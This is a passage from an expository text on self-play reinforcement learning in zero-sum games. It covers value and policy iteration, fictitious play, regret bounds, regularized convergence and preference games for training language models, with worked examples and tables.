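Very little of the proof depends on one player's gain being the other's loss, and the paper suggests that the argument may extend to games with more players and other payoffs. It would show only that learning converges in those games, because convergence implies a guaranteed result only in two-player zero-sum games.

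### How close the limit comes to minimax

KLENT approaches a policy that chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q is the move's value when both sides keep playing that policy. Economists call this policy a quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey showed in 1995 that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as τ shrinks to zero.

With m moves available, choosing in this way lowers the expected value by at most τ ln m compared with always choosing the move with the highest Q. If the game must end within h moves, these losses add up to at most h τ ln m, so the value of every position is within that distance of its minimax value. As τ shrinks, so does the bound, and the probability of choosing a move that is worse than the best by a fixed amount falls exponentially in 1/τ.

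The paper's test game, Count Up, is nearly the stone game in reverse. Players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a count that starts at 0, and whoever reaches 7 or more wins. A count of c corresponds to a pile of 7 − c stones, except that at a count of 6 both moves win. Working backwards through the seven positions gives the exact limit for any temperature.

| Temperature τ | Chance of the winning first move | Value for the first player |
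|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 0.998 |
| 0.03 | 100%, to more than 25 decimal places | 1.000 |

The published run that matched the theory's predicted limit after 2,000 games used τ = 1. At that temperature, the limit is far from perfect play. The first player can force a win but still picks the losing first move almost a quarter of the time. At τ = 0.03, the difference from minimax play is negligible in this game, where a mistake lowers the score by 2 points. In a game where the best two moves differ in value by 0.01 points, a player at the same temperature would choose the better one only about 58% of the time.

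### Games in which positions can recur

Backward induction fails when play can return to an earlier position, because no position is then safely "later" than another. Shapley's 1953 theorem covers such games and lets both players move at the same moment. Let v(s) be the value of position s for the first player. One sweep replaces every entry by

v(s) ← val over a, b of [ R(s, a, b) + γ × (average of v(s′) over the possible next positions s′) ].

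Here a and b are the two players' moves, and "val" is the minimax value, with mixed strategies allowed, of a one-round game whose payoff is the number in the bracket. The program thus treats the game as if it ended after this round and the players then received the value listed in the current table.

The convergence proof needs one step beyond the one-player case, to bound the difference between two minimax values. Suppose two tables differ by at most d. The payoffs of the two one-round games then differ by at most γd. A mixed strategy that guarantees x in one game guarantees at least x − γd in the other, because no payoff is lower by more than γd. The two minimax values therefore differ by at most γd. Each sweep thus multiplies the largest difference between any two tables by at most γ, so the sweeps converge to a single table v* from any starting table.

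The last step is to show that v* is the value of the real game. In every position, the first player can use a mixed strategy that is minimax for the one-round game built from v*. If play stopped after one round and the players then collected v* for the next position, this strategy would secure an expected total of at least v*(s) from position s. The same is true if play stops after n rounds, because each extra round secures at least the v* payment it replaces. The final payment has weight γⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, so the strategy secures at least v*(s) in the full game. By the same argument, the second player can hold the first player to at most v*(s). Both strategies depend only on the current position, so neither player gains by remembering how it arose.

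Shapley's own games had no discount factor. Instead, every pair of moves had some chance of ending the game, which has the same effect (Van der Wal, *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, 1981).

An example from Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, shows the sweeps at work. Each player picks option 1 or 2. If both pick 1, the first player receives 3 and they play again. If both pick 2, the first player receives 1 and they play again. If they differ, nobody receives anything then or later. The discount factor is 0.5. With v for the value of playing again, matching on 1 is worth 3 + 0.5v, matching on 2 is worth 1 + 0.5v, and differing is worth 0. The minimax value of that one-round game is

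(3 + 0.5v)(1 + 0.5v) / (4 + v).

Starting from 0, the sweeps give 0.75, then 0.977, then 1.043, and approach (−4 + 2√13)/3, which is about 1.070. In the limit, both players pick option 1 about 30% of the time. The rules contain only simple fractions, but the answer contains √13, so no finite sequence of additions, multiplications and divisions of those fractions can produce it exactly. Value iteration can therefore only get closer to the answer in this game, whereas it can solve the stone game exactly in five sweeps.

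Turn-taking games are the special case in which, in each position, one of the players has only one possible move. "Val" then becomes a maximum or minimum, and neither player needs to randomize.

### Minimax-Q

In 1994 Michael Littman turned Shapley's sweep into a learning rule, minimax-Q, just as Q-learning turns one-player value iteration into one. The program keeps an entry Q(s, a, b) for every position and pair of moves and updates it by

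Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ × val of the entries at s′ ].

Szepesvári and Littman published the convergence proof in 1999. It is similar to the proof for Q-learning, with Shapley's contraction moving the entries towards v*. It requires the same kind of step sizes, and the players must keep trying every pair of moves in every position.

According to the supplementary materials for *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, minimax-Q requires each player to see the opponent's moves, know that the game is zero-sum, and solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, at every update. A program playing both sides of a game meets the first two requirements automatically. In a turn-taking game it doesn't need the linear program either, and minimax-Q reduces to the negamax form of Q-learning above, with a discount factor.

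Minimax-Q also doesn't learn to exploit a weak opponent. Even if the opponent repeats the same mistake forever, the table's entries converge to the same minimax values. This is an advantage in self-play, because the current copy's weaknesses don't affect the final values.

The proof does not carry over to two learners that each run ordinary Q-learning and treat the other as part of the environment. Each learner's rewards then depend on a policy that keeps changing, and the method can diverge. The decentralized algorithm avoids this by having each player update its estimates for its own moves quickly and its estimates of the positions' values slowly. The one-round game at each position therefore stays almost fixed while the players learn it. The remaining error in the values is at most proportional to the final temperature of the players' random choices.

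### Why policy iteration can go wrong

In the one-player corridor, policy iteration improved the policy in every round, because switching to moves with a higher value could only raise the total. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, identify the step that fails with two players. When both players switch at once, one is trying to raise the value and the other to lower it, so the new pair of policies may be worth more or less than the old pair, and the four-step proof from the one-player section fails at the start.

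In 1966, Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp avoided the problem with a two-step iterative method that evaluates one player's policy against the opponent's best response.

1. Using the current table, find the second player's minimax strategy in each position's one-round game. Together these strategies make up a policy g.
2. Hold g fixed and work out the most that the first player could get against it. This is a complete one-player problem, and its values become the new table W.

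The second player next switches to a policy g′ that is minimax for the one-round games built from W. If the players collect W after one round, keeping g would concede exactly W, so g′ concedes at most W. Playing g′ for further rounds cannot raise this amount, so the new table is no higher than W anywhere. It is also no higher than the table that one of Shapley's sweeps would produce from W, and it is never below v*, because no policy can concede less than the minimax value. The second player's exploitability therefore never rises, and the method converges because its error shrinks at least as fast as in value iteration.

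The method takes a lot of computation because each round requires solving a one-player problem. Winnicki and Srikant cite a result that the number of such problems can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 can multiply that number by ten.

In 1969, M. A. Pollatschek and B. Avi-Itzhak proposed a rule that takes less computation. It finds both players' minimax strategies in the one-round games, then evaluates the two resulting policies against each other. Because both policies are fixed, the evaluation only requires solving a system of linear equations. The rule is also closer to ordinary self-play, which scores the current policy by playing it against itself and does not search for its worst opponent.

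Van der Wal (1978), in *Discounted Markov games*, showed that the rule need not converge. It can loop forever even in a game with a single position and simultaneous moves. The first player chooses Top or Bottom while the second chooses Left or Right. The first player receives 3 for Top–Left, 6 for Top–Right, 2 for Bottom–Left and 1 for Bottom–Right. After Top–Right, the game ends with probability 2/3. In every other case, the players return to the same position. The discount factor γ is 0.75.

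If the value table gives the position the value v, then Top–Right is worth 6 + 0.25v, and each of the other pairs is worth its payoff plus 0.75v. The table below shows the one-round game for three values of v, the minimax pair in each, and what that pair is worth if both players play it forever.

| v | Top–Left | Top–Right | Bottom–Left | Bottom–Right | Minimax pair | Worth of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
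| 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 | Bottom–Right | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | Top–Left | 12 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | Top–Right | 8 |

The minimax value is 8, with Top against Right. The Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak rule starts from a table of 0, picks Top–Left and gets 12. At 12, continuing the game is worth so much to the first player that the second chooses Right, hoping to end it, and the first chooses Bottom to keep it going. That pair earns only 1 per round, so the table drops to 4. Continuing is now worth much less, so both players return to Top–Left, and the table goes back to 12. The rule alternates between these two pairs forever and never tries Top–Right. At each stage, one of the two players has a policy with an exploitability of 4.

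Hoffman and Karp's method starts with the same table and the same choice of Left, which also gives 12. It then chooses Right for the second player but leaves the first player free to respond. The first player's best response is Top, worth 8, and the method finishes there.

The loop is a known weakness of Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly replacing a curve with a straight line. Raghavan notes that the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak rule is closely linked to this method. In this game, plotting the result of one sweep against v gives a line with a slope of 0.75 up to v = 6, 0.25 from 6 to 10, and 0.75 after that. Extending either steep part until the result equals v jumps over the flatter middle, where the true answer lies. In a one-player game, the player takes the maximum of several straight lines, so the slope can only increase with v and the method cannot jump back and forth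 like this.

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proved convergence under a condition that Raghavan reproduces. From any current position, each possible next position has a highest and a lowest probability of being reached, depending on the moves chosen. The differences between these two probabilities, summed over all next positions, must be at most (1 − γ)/γ, so the players must have little influence over which position comes next. If a player can choose with certainty between two next positions, the sum is at least 2, and the condition holds only if γ is 1/3 or less. This excludes almost any board game at the usual discount factors.

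This rule can also fail in games without simultaneous moves. Winnicki and Srikant cite Anne Condon's 1990 work for such a failure. Condon studied games in which either one player or chance determines the move at each position.

This danger disappears if the game is guaranteed to end. In the first round, the rule picks the right moves in the last positions, and each later round extends the correct values back by at least one move. Here is the stone game when both copies start with "always take one" and keep their current move in a tie.

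| Stones left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| After round 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| After round 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| After round 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The value computed for the pile of seven changes from a win to a loss and back to a win, and the value for the pile of five is correct at first, then wrong, then correct again. Results against the current copy can therefore get worse while the policy is converging to perfect play. From round 3 on, all seven values are correct.

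### Repairs for games that can loop

In 1991, Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski proposed a fix that keeps the direction of the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak step but shortens it until the table fits Shapley's equation better than before. They measured the fit by summing the squares of the changes that one more sweep would make to the entries. In 2016, other researchers suspected a gap in the convergence proof, and *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) confirmed it with a game of three positions.

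Only one player in that game has a choice, and that player wants the total to be low. Both available moves give −0.707. One leads to a position that gives −0.5 on every turn forever, and the other to a position that gives +0.5 forever. With γ = 0.6, those positions are worth −1.25 and +1.25. In a table of zeros, the two moves look equally good. If the program breaks the tie in favour of the wrong move, the proposed step moves the entries for the two later positions towards their correct values. Once those entries differ, however, the other move becomes the better one in the first position, and the fit there gets worse. For a small step of size t, the sum of squares falls by about 1.00t in the two later positions and rises by about 1.12t in the first. The overall sum therefore rises however short the step is, and the program keeps shortening it forever.

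Winnicki and Srikant's repair is to look further ahead before choosing. The program first applies H − 1 of Shapley's sweeps to the table. It then finds the minimax pair for the result and evaluates that pair over m further moves. The original rule is the case H = 1. Their theorem guarantees convergence in every discounted zero-sum game if

γᴴ⁻¹ + 2(1 + γᵐ) γᴴ⁻¹ / (1 − γ) < 1.

The proof tracks the table's distance from v* instead of relying on steady improvement. Suppose the program evaluates the pair completely and the table starts within d of v*.

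1. After H − 1 sweeps, the table is within γᴴ⁻¹d of v*.
2. One more sweep would change it by at most (1 + γ)γᴴ⁻¹d, because both the old and the new table are that close to v*.
3. For the chosen pair, the first move of evaluation has exactly the effect of that sweep. Each later move changes the table by at most γ times as much as the one before, so the complete evaluation moves it by at most (1 + γ)γᴴ⁻¹d/(1 − γ).
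4. Adding the distances from steps 1 and 3 gives at most 2γᴴ⁻¹d/(1 − γ). If H is large enough, this is less than d, and every round ends closer to v* than it began.

In the game with the loop, two sweeps lower the table's value from 12 to 10 and then to 8.5. The minimax pair at 8.5 is Top–Right, and evaluating it gives 8, the right answer. So H = 3 is enough there, although the theorem's condition requires H = 9. With complete evaluation, the required H rises steeply as γ approaches 1, from 30 at γ = 0.9 to 529 at γ = 0.99. Winnicki and Srikant point out that AlphaZero also looks ahead, but its tree search samples only some lines of play, while their theorem assumes exact sweeps over every position.

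Bertsekas gives another convergent variant in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control* (2021). According to Winnicki and Srikant, this variant must store considerably more numbers.

In each round, Badger and colleagues' own method, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration, takes the fast Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak step and checks the new table's residual, which is the largest change that one more sweep would make to any entry. A residual of zero means that the table is exactly v*. If the new residual is at most γ times the old table's residual, the program accepts the new table. If not, it can try to repair the new table with a limited number of sweeps. If that would take too many, it discards the new table and applies one ordinary sweep to the old one. Apart from rounding errors, the residual therefore shrinks by at least the factor γ in every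 round, so the method cannot loop.

In the looping game, the tables 12 and 4 both have a residual of 2. The check requires a residual of 1.5 or less, so the step from 12 to 4 fails. Without repairs, the program instead sweeps 12 down to 10, where the first player's two options tie. If the program picks Top, it reaches 8 at once. If it picks Bottom, it proposes 4 again, rejects it, sweeps down to 8.5 and reaches 8 in the next round.

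The program can also use the residual to decide when to stop. Badger and colleagues prove that if a table has residual ρ, neither player can gain more than 2γρ/(1 − γ) by deviating alone from the minimax pair computed from that table. At γ = 0.9, a residual of 0.001 guarantees that neither can gain more than 0.018. The program can calculate this bound without knowing the true values.

They timed the methods on two sets of simultaneous-move games, with 200 to 1,000 positions in the larger set.

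| Method | Median time, small games | Median time, large games | Convergence proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 s | 253 s | yes |
| Winnicki–Srikant | 1.0 s | too slow to include | yes |
| Hoffman–Karp | 0.5 s | too slow to include | yes |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 s | 2.3 s | no |
| Filar–Tolwinski | 0.3 s | 2.4 s | no |
| Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration | 0.3 s | 2.3 s | yes |

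The check adds almost no computation, and on these games the unsafe rules were just as fast. But on a set of inventory problems, in which a planner faces an adversary who can shift the odds within limits, the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak rule got stuck in a cycle, while the checked version converged. All six methods require the rules of the game to be known and recompute the whole table, and Badger and colleagues leave open how their results relate to programs that learn from play.

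## Games whose best strategy is random

Shapley's sweeps and minimax-Q use a solver to find the best mixed strategy for the one-round game at each position. Ordinary self-play has no such solver and instead shifts the program towards moves that do well against its current copy. If the best policy is random, the program can keep shifting forever without getting any closer to minimax play, even with one position and a perfectly accurate table.

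### A cycle in matching pennies

Suppose each player in matching pennies knows exactly what heads and tails would earn against the opponent's current policy, and always switches to the better side. The first player wins if the sides match, and both start with heads. The second player therefore switches to tails. The first player follows to tails, the second goes back to heads, and the first follows again. After four rounds, both are showing heads again.

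In every round, both tables are correct for the opponent's current policy, but that policy is about to change. Both policies have an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

Over the four rounds, each player shows heads half the time, which is the minimax frequency only because the payoffs are equal. If a match on heads paid the first player 2 instead of 1, the cycle would stay the same, but the minimax policy for both players would be to show heads 40% of the time. That policy guarantees the first player an average of 0.2 per round, while showing heads half the time guarantees only 0. So averaging a program's replies to its latest copy does not generally give minimax play.

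### Fictitious play by hand

In fictitious play, each player replies to the opponent's whole record rather than just the latest move. Here are the first rounds of ordinary matching pennies. Both players choose heads (H) over tails (T) in a tie, and records list heads first.

| Round | Second player's record | First player shows | First player's record | Second player shows | First player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
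| 1 | 0–0 | H | 0–0 | H | +1 |
| 2 | 1–0 | H | 1–0 | T | −1 |
| 3 | 1–1 | H | 2–0 | T | −1 |
| 4 | 1–2 | T | 3–0 | T | +1 |
| 5 | 1–3 | T | 3–1 | T | +1 |
| 6 | 1–4 | T | 3–2 | T | +1 |
| 7 | 1–5 | T | 3–3 | H | −1 |
| 8 | 2–5 | T | 3–4 | H | −1 |
| 9 | 3–5 | T | 3–5 | H | −1 |
| 10 | 4–5 | T | 3–6 | H | −1 |
| 11 | 5–5 | H | 3–7 | H | +1 |

The players still switch in response to each other, but less and less often. The first player shows heads 3 times, then tails 7 times, then heads 11 times, with each run 4 rounds longer than the last. The total number of rounds grows faster than the length of a run, so each run has less effect on the average. After 10 rounds, the first player's average policy is 30% heads, with an exploitability of 0.4. At the end of the hundredth run, after 20,100 rounds, the average policy's exploitability is 0.01. Halving the exploitability takes about four times as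 many rounds, so it shrinks like 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds.

In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that the average policies approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Her proof implies that the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of moves available to the two players. With ten moves each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving the error could take 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

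Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. In 2014 Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan disproved this for the case where an adversary can break ties in the most harmful way. The conjecture remained open for games without such ties until *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) presented a ten-move game where no ties occur after the first round and the error shrinks only like t^(−1/3).

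Wang's game is built from rock-paper-scissors. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start with the same move and break ties the same way play one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks and so on. A move's score is the total it would have earned against the opponent's past moves. The exploitability of the average policy is the highest score divided by the number of rounds. A move earns 0 against itself, so its score does not change while both players repeat it, and the highest score rises only around a switch. After 900 rounds, each player has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The highest score is 20, so the exploitability is 20/900, or 0.022. After 3,600 rounds, the highest score is 40 and the exploitability is half as large.

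In Wang's game, nine of the ten moves form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth is played only in the first round, to set the starting scores. Play stays in one copy for a while and then moves to the next. The payoffs between copies undo the progress made in each, as if fictitious play had to start again. The highest score then grows like t^(2/3) instead of √t.

In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono extended this in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 moves per player in which the error after t rounds shrinks like t^(−1/k). Halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds with 20 moves (k = 4), and 256 times as many with 76 moves (k = 8), so no single exponent works for all games. They developed the games with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof has a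 machine-checked version in Lean.

Karlin's rate holds in some families of games. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves it for a generalized rock-paper-scissors when both players start the same way. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which properties of a game guarantee that rate, and whether fictitious play with a fixed tie-breaking rule can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows.

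In a game with several moves, playing the average of past policies means picking one at random before the game and following it to the end. Picking a new policy at every position could combine one policy's opening with another's ending, which may be much worse than either policy.

### Two low-regret players have good averages

A player's regret after T rounds is how much more the player would have earned by playing the best single move in every round, against the same moves by the opponent. A learning rule has low regret if regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows, against any opponent.

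If both players have low regret, their average policies approach equilibrium. To prove this, let u(x, y) be the first player's expected result when the players use policies x and y. Let x̄ and ȳ be their average policies, g the first player's average result per round, and R₁ and R₂ the players' regrets.

1. Playing x in every round would have earned the first player u(x, ȳ) per round, because the average result against a series of policies equals the result against their average. By the definition of regret, u(x, ȳ) ≤ g + R₁/T for every x.
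2. In the same way, u(x̄, y) ≥ g − R₂/T for every y, because the second player wants a low result.
3. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ (R₁ + R₂)/T.

The left side is the sum of the two average policies' exploitabilities. Neither can be negative, so both go to zero.

Fictitious play needed its own proof because it is not a low-regret rule. Its next move is predictable, so an opponent who knows the rule can win every round of matching pennies. Over T rounds the player then earns −T, while playing the better side of the coin every round would have earned at least 0.

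Multiplicative weights does have low regret. It plays each move with probability proportional to exp(η × the move's total score so far). With m moves, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a step size η chosen to suit the number of rounds T, the regret is at most √(2T ln m). After 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, each player's regret is at most 118, so the exploitabilities of the two average policies sum to at most 0.024.

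A program can also discover its policies one at a time. In a method called double oracle, the program starts with a few policies, solves the small game in which players choose among them, adds the best replies to that solution, and repeats. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Papadaki, 2026) gives each new policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. This weight is easy to compute because, as in step 1, a policy's total past result depends only on the opponent's average. In tests on poker, Goofspiel (a card game with simultaneous bids) and simple matrix games, a version that partly discounts this history often had substantially lower exploitability than one that gave new policies equal weights.

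### Why the last policy can keep circling

The regret proof concerns averages and doesn't apply to the last policy. In matching pennies, multiplicative weights moves the current policies away from equilibrium.

Let a be the logarithm of the first player's odds of showing heads, and b the same for the second player. At equilibrium, both are zero. Near equilibrium, heads earns the first player about b more than tails, and earns the second player about a less than tails. One round of learning is therefore approximately

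a ← a + ηb and b ← b − ηa.

Squaring and adding shows that each round multiplies a² + b² by 1 + η², so the policies get farther from equilibrium. With η = 0.1, they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds, and their distance from it doubles about every 140 rounds. The distance still grows with a smaller η, but more slowly.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same behavior for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes multiplicative weights. The average policy converges while the current policy cycles around the equilibrium. An average is easy to store when the policy is a table with two entries, but a program whose policy is a large neural network would have to store many old networks or train another one to imitate their average.

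### How regularization makes the last policy settle

Regularization adds a reward for randomness or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. KLENT, the algorithm from the previous section, has a bonus for randomness with temperature τ and a penalty β on sudden changes. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, its update is approximately

a ← (βa + b)/(τ + β) and b ← (βb − a)/(τ + β).

Each round now multiplies a² + b² by (β² + 1)/(τ + β)². The policies converge if this factor is below 1, that is, when τ(τ + 2β) > 1.

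*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* proves the general form of this condition for one-round zero-sum games with payoff matrix R. The last policy converges at a steady rate from any start close enough to the regularized equilibrium if

α(α + 2β) > ‖R‖²/4,

where α is the paper's symbol for the temperature τ. The norm ‖R‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and it is 2 in matching pennies, so the right side is 1.

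| Temperature α | Penalty β | α(α + 2β) | Distance from equilibrium, per round | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | × 0.94 | converges |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.69 | × 1.09 | oscillates |

The researchers also tried many other settings, and the boundary between convergence and oscillation matched the formula. An earlier theorem by Samuel Sokota and colleagues required αβ > ‖R‖². When β is 1, that means a temperature above 4, and the new condition lowers this threshold to 0.414.

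A low temperature requires slow updates, which means a large β. KLENT's board-game settings are a temperature of 0.03 and a β of 0.1, but at that temperature matching pennies requires a β above 16.6. The convergence proof for turn-taking games of limited length has no such requirement.

Regularization can also shift the point where the policies settle. In ordinary matching pennies that point is still half-and-half, because the randomness bonus favors neither side. In the version where a match on heads pays 2, the first player's minimax strategy is to show heads 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5, the first player instead settles at 44.9%, with an exploitability of 0.098. At τ = 0.05, the frequency is 40.4% and the exploitability is 0.008.

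*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024) analyzes a smoothed form of fictitious play. It proves that if each player sees the other's mixed strategy, the sum of the exploitabilities of the two players' last policies falls to ε in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². If players see only their own payoffs, the bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than 1/ε⁸.

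Another way to remove the shift is to keep the temperature fixed and update the reference policy. The program solves the regularized game, makes the solution its new reference, and solves again. Wang and colleagues prove that each new solution is strictly closer to an equilibrium of the original game, unless the program has already reached one. If a solution equals its own reference, the penalty has no effect there, so the policies are also an equilibrium of the original game.

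In the game where heads pays 2, the two players' exploitabilities add up to 0.139 after the first solution at τ = 0.5. Moving the reference once lowers the sum to 0.041, and moving it a second time lowers it to 0.028. At that point, one player shows heads 39.3% of the time and the other 39.7%.

### How many games a table needs

For games with many positions, there are bounds on the amount of play needed when the program starts without knowing the rules. They use five quantities:

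- S, the number of positions;
- A and B, the numbers of moves available to the first and second player in each position;
- H, the number of rounds in a game, each with a reward between 0 and 1;
- ε, the largest allowed sum of the two players' exploitabilities.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) gave two algorithms that need a number of games proportional to S, whereas the earlier bound by Bai and Jin grew with S². Nash Q-learning keeps an entry for every pair of moves. Nash V-learning has each player learn only about their own moves, which replaces AB with A + B in the bound. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) added a third algorithm, Nash-VI, which estimates the rules from the games played so far, then runs value iteration on the estimate, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.

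One example is a small game with 100 positions, 10 moves per player and 10 rounds, with ε = 0.01. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Games needed, in general | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and Jin's algorithm | H⁴S²AB/ε² | 100 trillion |
| Nash V-learning | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | 20 trillion |
| Nash Q-learning | H⁵SAB/ε² | 10 trillion |
| Nash-VI | H³SAB/ε² | 100 billion |
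| Lower bound for any method | H³S(A + B)/ε² | 20 billion |

The lower bound means that some games of this size require about that much play, whatever the algorithm, though others can be much easier. Even so, 20 billion is a lot for a game whose positions would fit on one sheet of paper. The number of games needed grows with 1/ε², so greater accuracy requires much more play.

Nash V-learning's bound grows most slowly with the number of moves, but it outputs a mixture of past policies that is awkward to store and play. Nash-VI produces a single policy that depends only on the current position and round. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that Nash-VI's bound takes the simple form in the table only after a large amount of play. In the example, that threshold is also about 100 billion games. Their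 algorithm matches Nash-VI's bound after enough play and uses memory proportional to SABH instead of S²ABH.

Bai and colleagues also found that learning the best reply to a fixed, unknown opponent can be harder than learning an equilibrium. If the opponent's moves may depend on the whole history of a game, the task is as hard as *learning parity with noise*, a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. In self-play, the program controls both sides, so it never has to work out how an unknown opponent plays.

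### Hidden information

Matching pennies can also be played in turns. The first player puts a coin under a cup, and the second player then chooses a side. The first move leads to one of two positions, and in each the second player has a choice that is certain to win. But the second player can't tell the positions apart, so they can't use a table with a separate entry for each one during play. The table needs an entry for each information state, which is everything a player has seen so far.

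Backward induction fails here even though the game ends after two moves. The second player's best choice depends on how often the first player hides heads, and the first player's best frequency depends on the second player's policy, so neither can be solved first. Self-play that looks only for the highest-value move ends with a policy that always picks the same side, which is as exploitable as a policy can be.

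Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, solves such games with a full table. It runs a separate low-regret rule at every information state. Each rule weights a result by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead the game to that state if the player were trying to reach it. With this weighting, the player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets at the information states. If those regrets all grow slowly, the total does too, and the average policies approach equilibrium by the regret proof. The guarantee again does not cover the last policy.

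Researchers have built neural-network versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR for games too large for tables, partly because they expected ordinary self-play to fail. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* by comparing these versions with ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make a move more likely when it does better than expected. The policy-gradient methods also had a larger bonus for randomness than is usual in one-player problems and a limit on the size of each change to the strategy.

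The test games were liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex where players can't see each other's moves. They have between 6 and 27 million information states, few enough to compute exploitability exactly. Across 7,000 training runs, none of the specialized methods outperformed the ordinary ones. In one hidden version of tic-tac-toe, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the policy-gradient method *magnetic mirror descent* beat the tested versions of fictitious play and CFR by an average of 0.30 per game, and the tested version of double oracle by 0.40.

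This is good evidence that regularized self-play works well in practice, but it doesn't settle which approach is best. Rudolph and colleagues tested only one program from each specialized family, on five games, four of them similar, and stopped every run after 10 million steps. Their preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods would keep improving with more training.

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, improved on these methods by removing a source of noise. In the cup game at equilibrium, hiding heads is worth 0, but each game returns +1 or −1 depending on the second player's random choice. With one player, such noise fades as the policy becomes less random, but it never fades in a game whose best policy is random. Fan and Farina's method averages over the possible later moves instead of using only the one played.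 It lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned policy-gradient methods on three of the games described above.

In two-player no-limit poker, the same method won an average of 0.033 big blinds per hand against the program Slumbot over a million hands, with an uncertainty of 0.019. The big blind is the larger forced bet. The researchers don't consider this a decisive win. They also note that no general theorem guarantees that their method converges when it uses neural networks.

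Self-play has also produced Ataraxos, a very strong program for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, then beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. A second neural network estimates what the hidden pieces are, so the program can search through likely positions. The match shows how strong Ataraxos is against one expert, but doesn't measure its exploitability.

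### Preference games for language models

Developers now use results about the last policy to train language models. In a preference game, two copies of a model answer the same question, and a separate model, trained on human judgments, estimates the probability that people would prefer the first answer. Each copy's goal is to give the preferred answer, so one copy's gain is the other's loss.

The best policy in such a game may be random, because a group's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors but with smaller margins. A model that always gives A loses two thirds of comparisons against one that always gives C, but a model that chooses among the three with equal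 probability wins half of all comparisons against any policy that uses these answers.

A guarantee about the average policy is of little use here, because using that policy would require storing many versions of a large model and drawing one for each answer. Wang and colleagues designed their moving-reference method for this setting, so that only the final model has to be kept. In practice, they replace the reference after a fixed number of training steps, because it is hard to tell when the current regularized game has been solved.

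Other researchers keep the reference fixed, usually at the model as it was before this training, to preserve that model's good qualities. *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that penalizing departures from a fixed reference can also reduce the amount of play needed. The regret of its algorithms grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds instead of the square root. From ten thousand rounds to a million, the square root grows tenfold and the logarithm by half. The bound on regret is inversely proportional to the strength of the penalty, so weakening the penalty to stay closer to the original game also reduces the benefit.

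## What the proofs need besides a table

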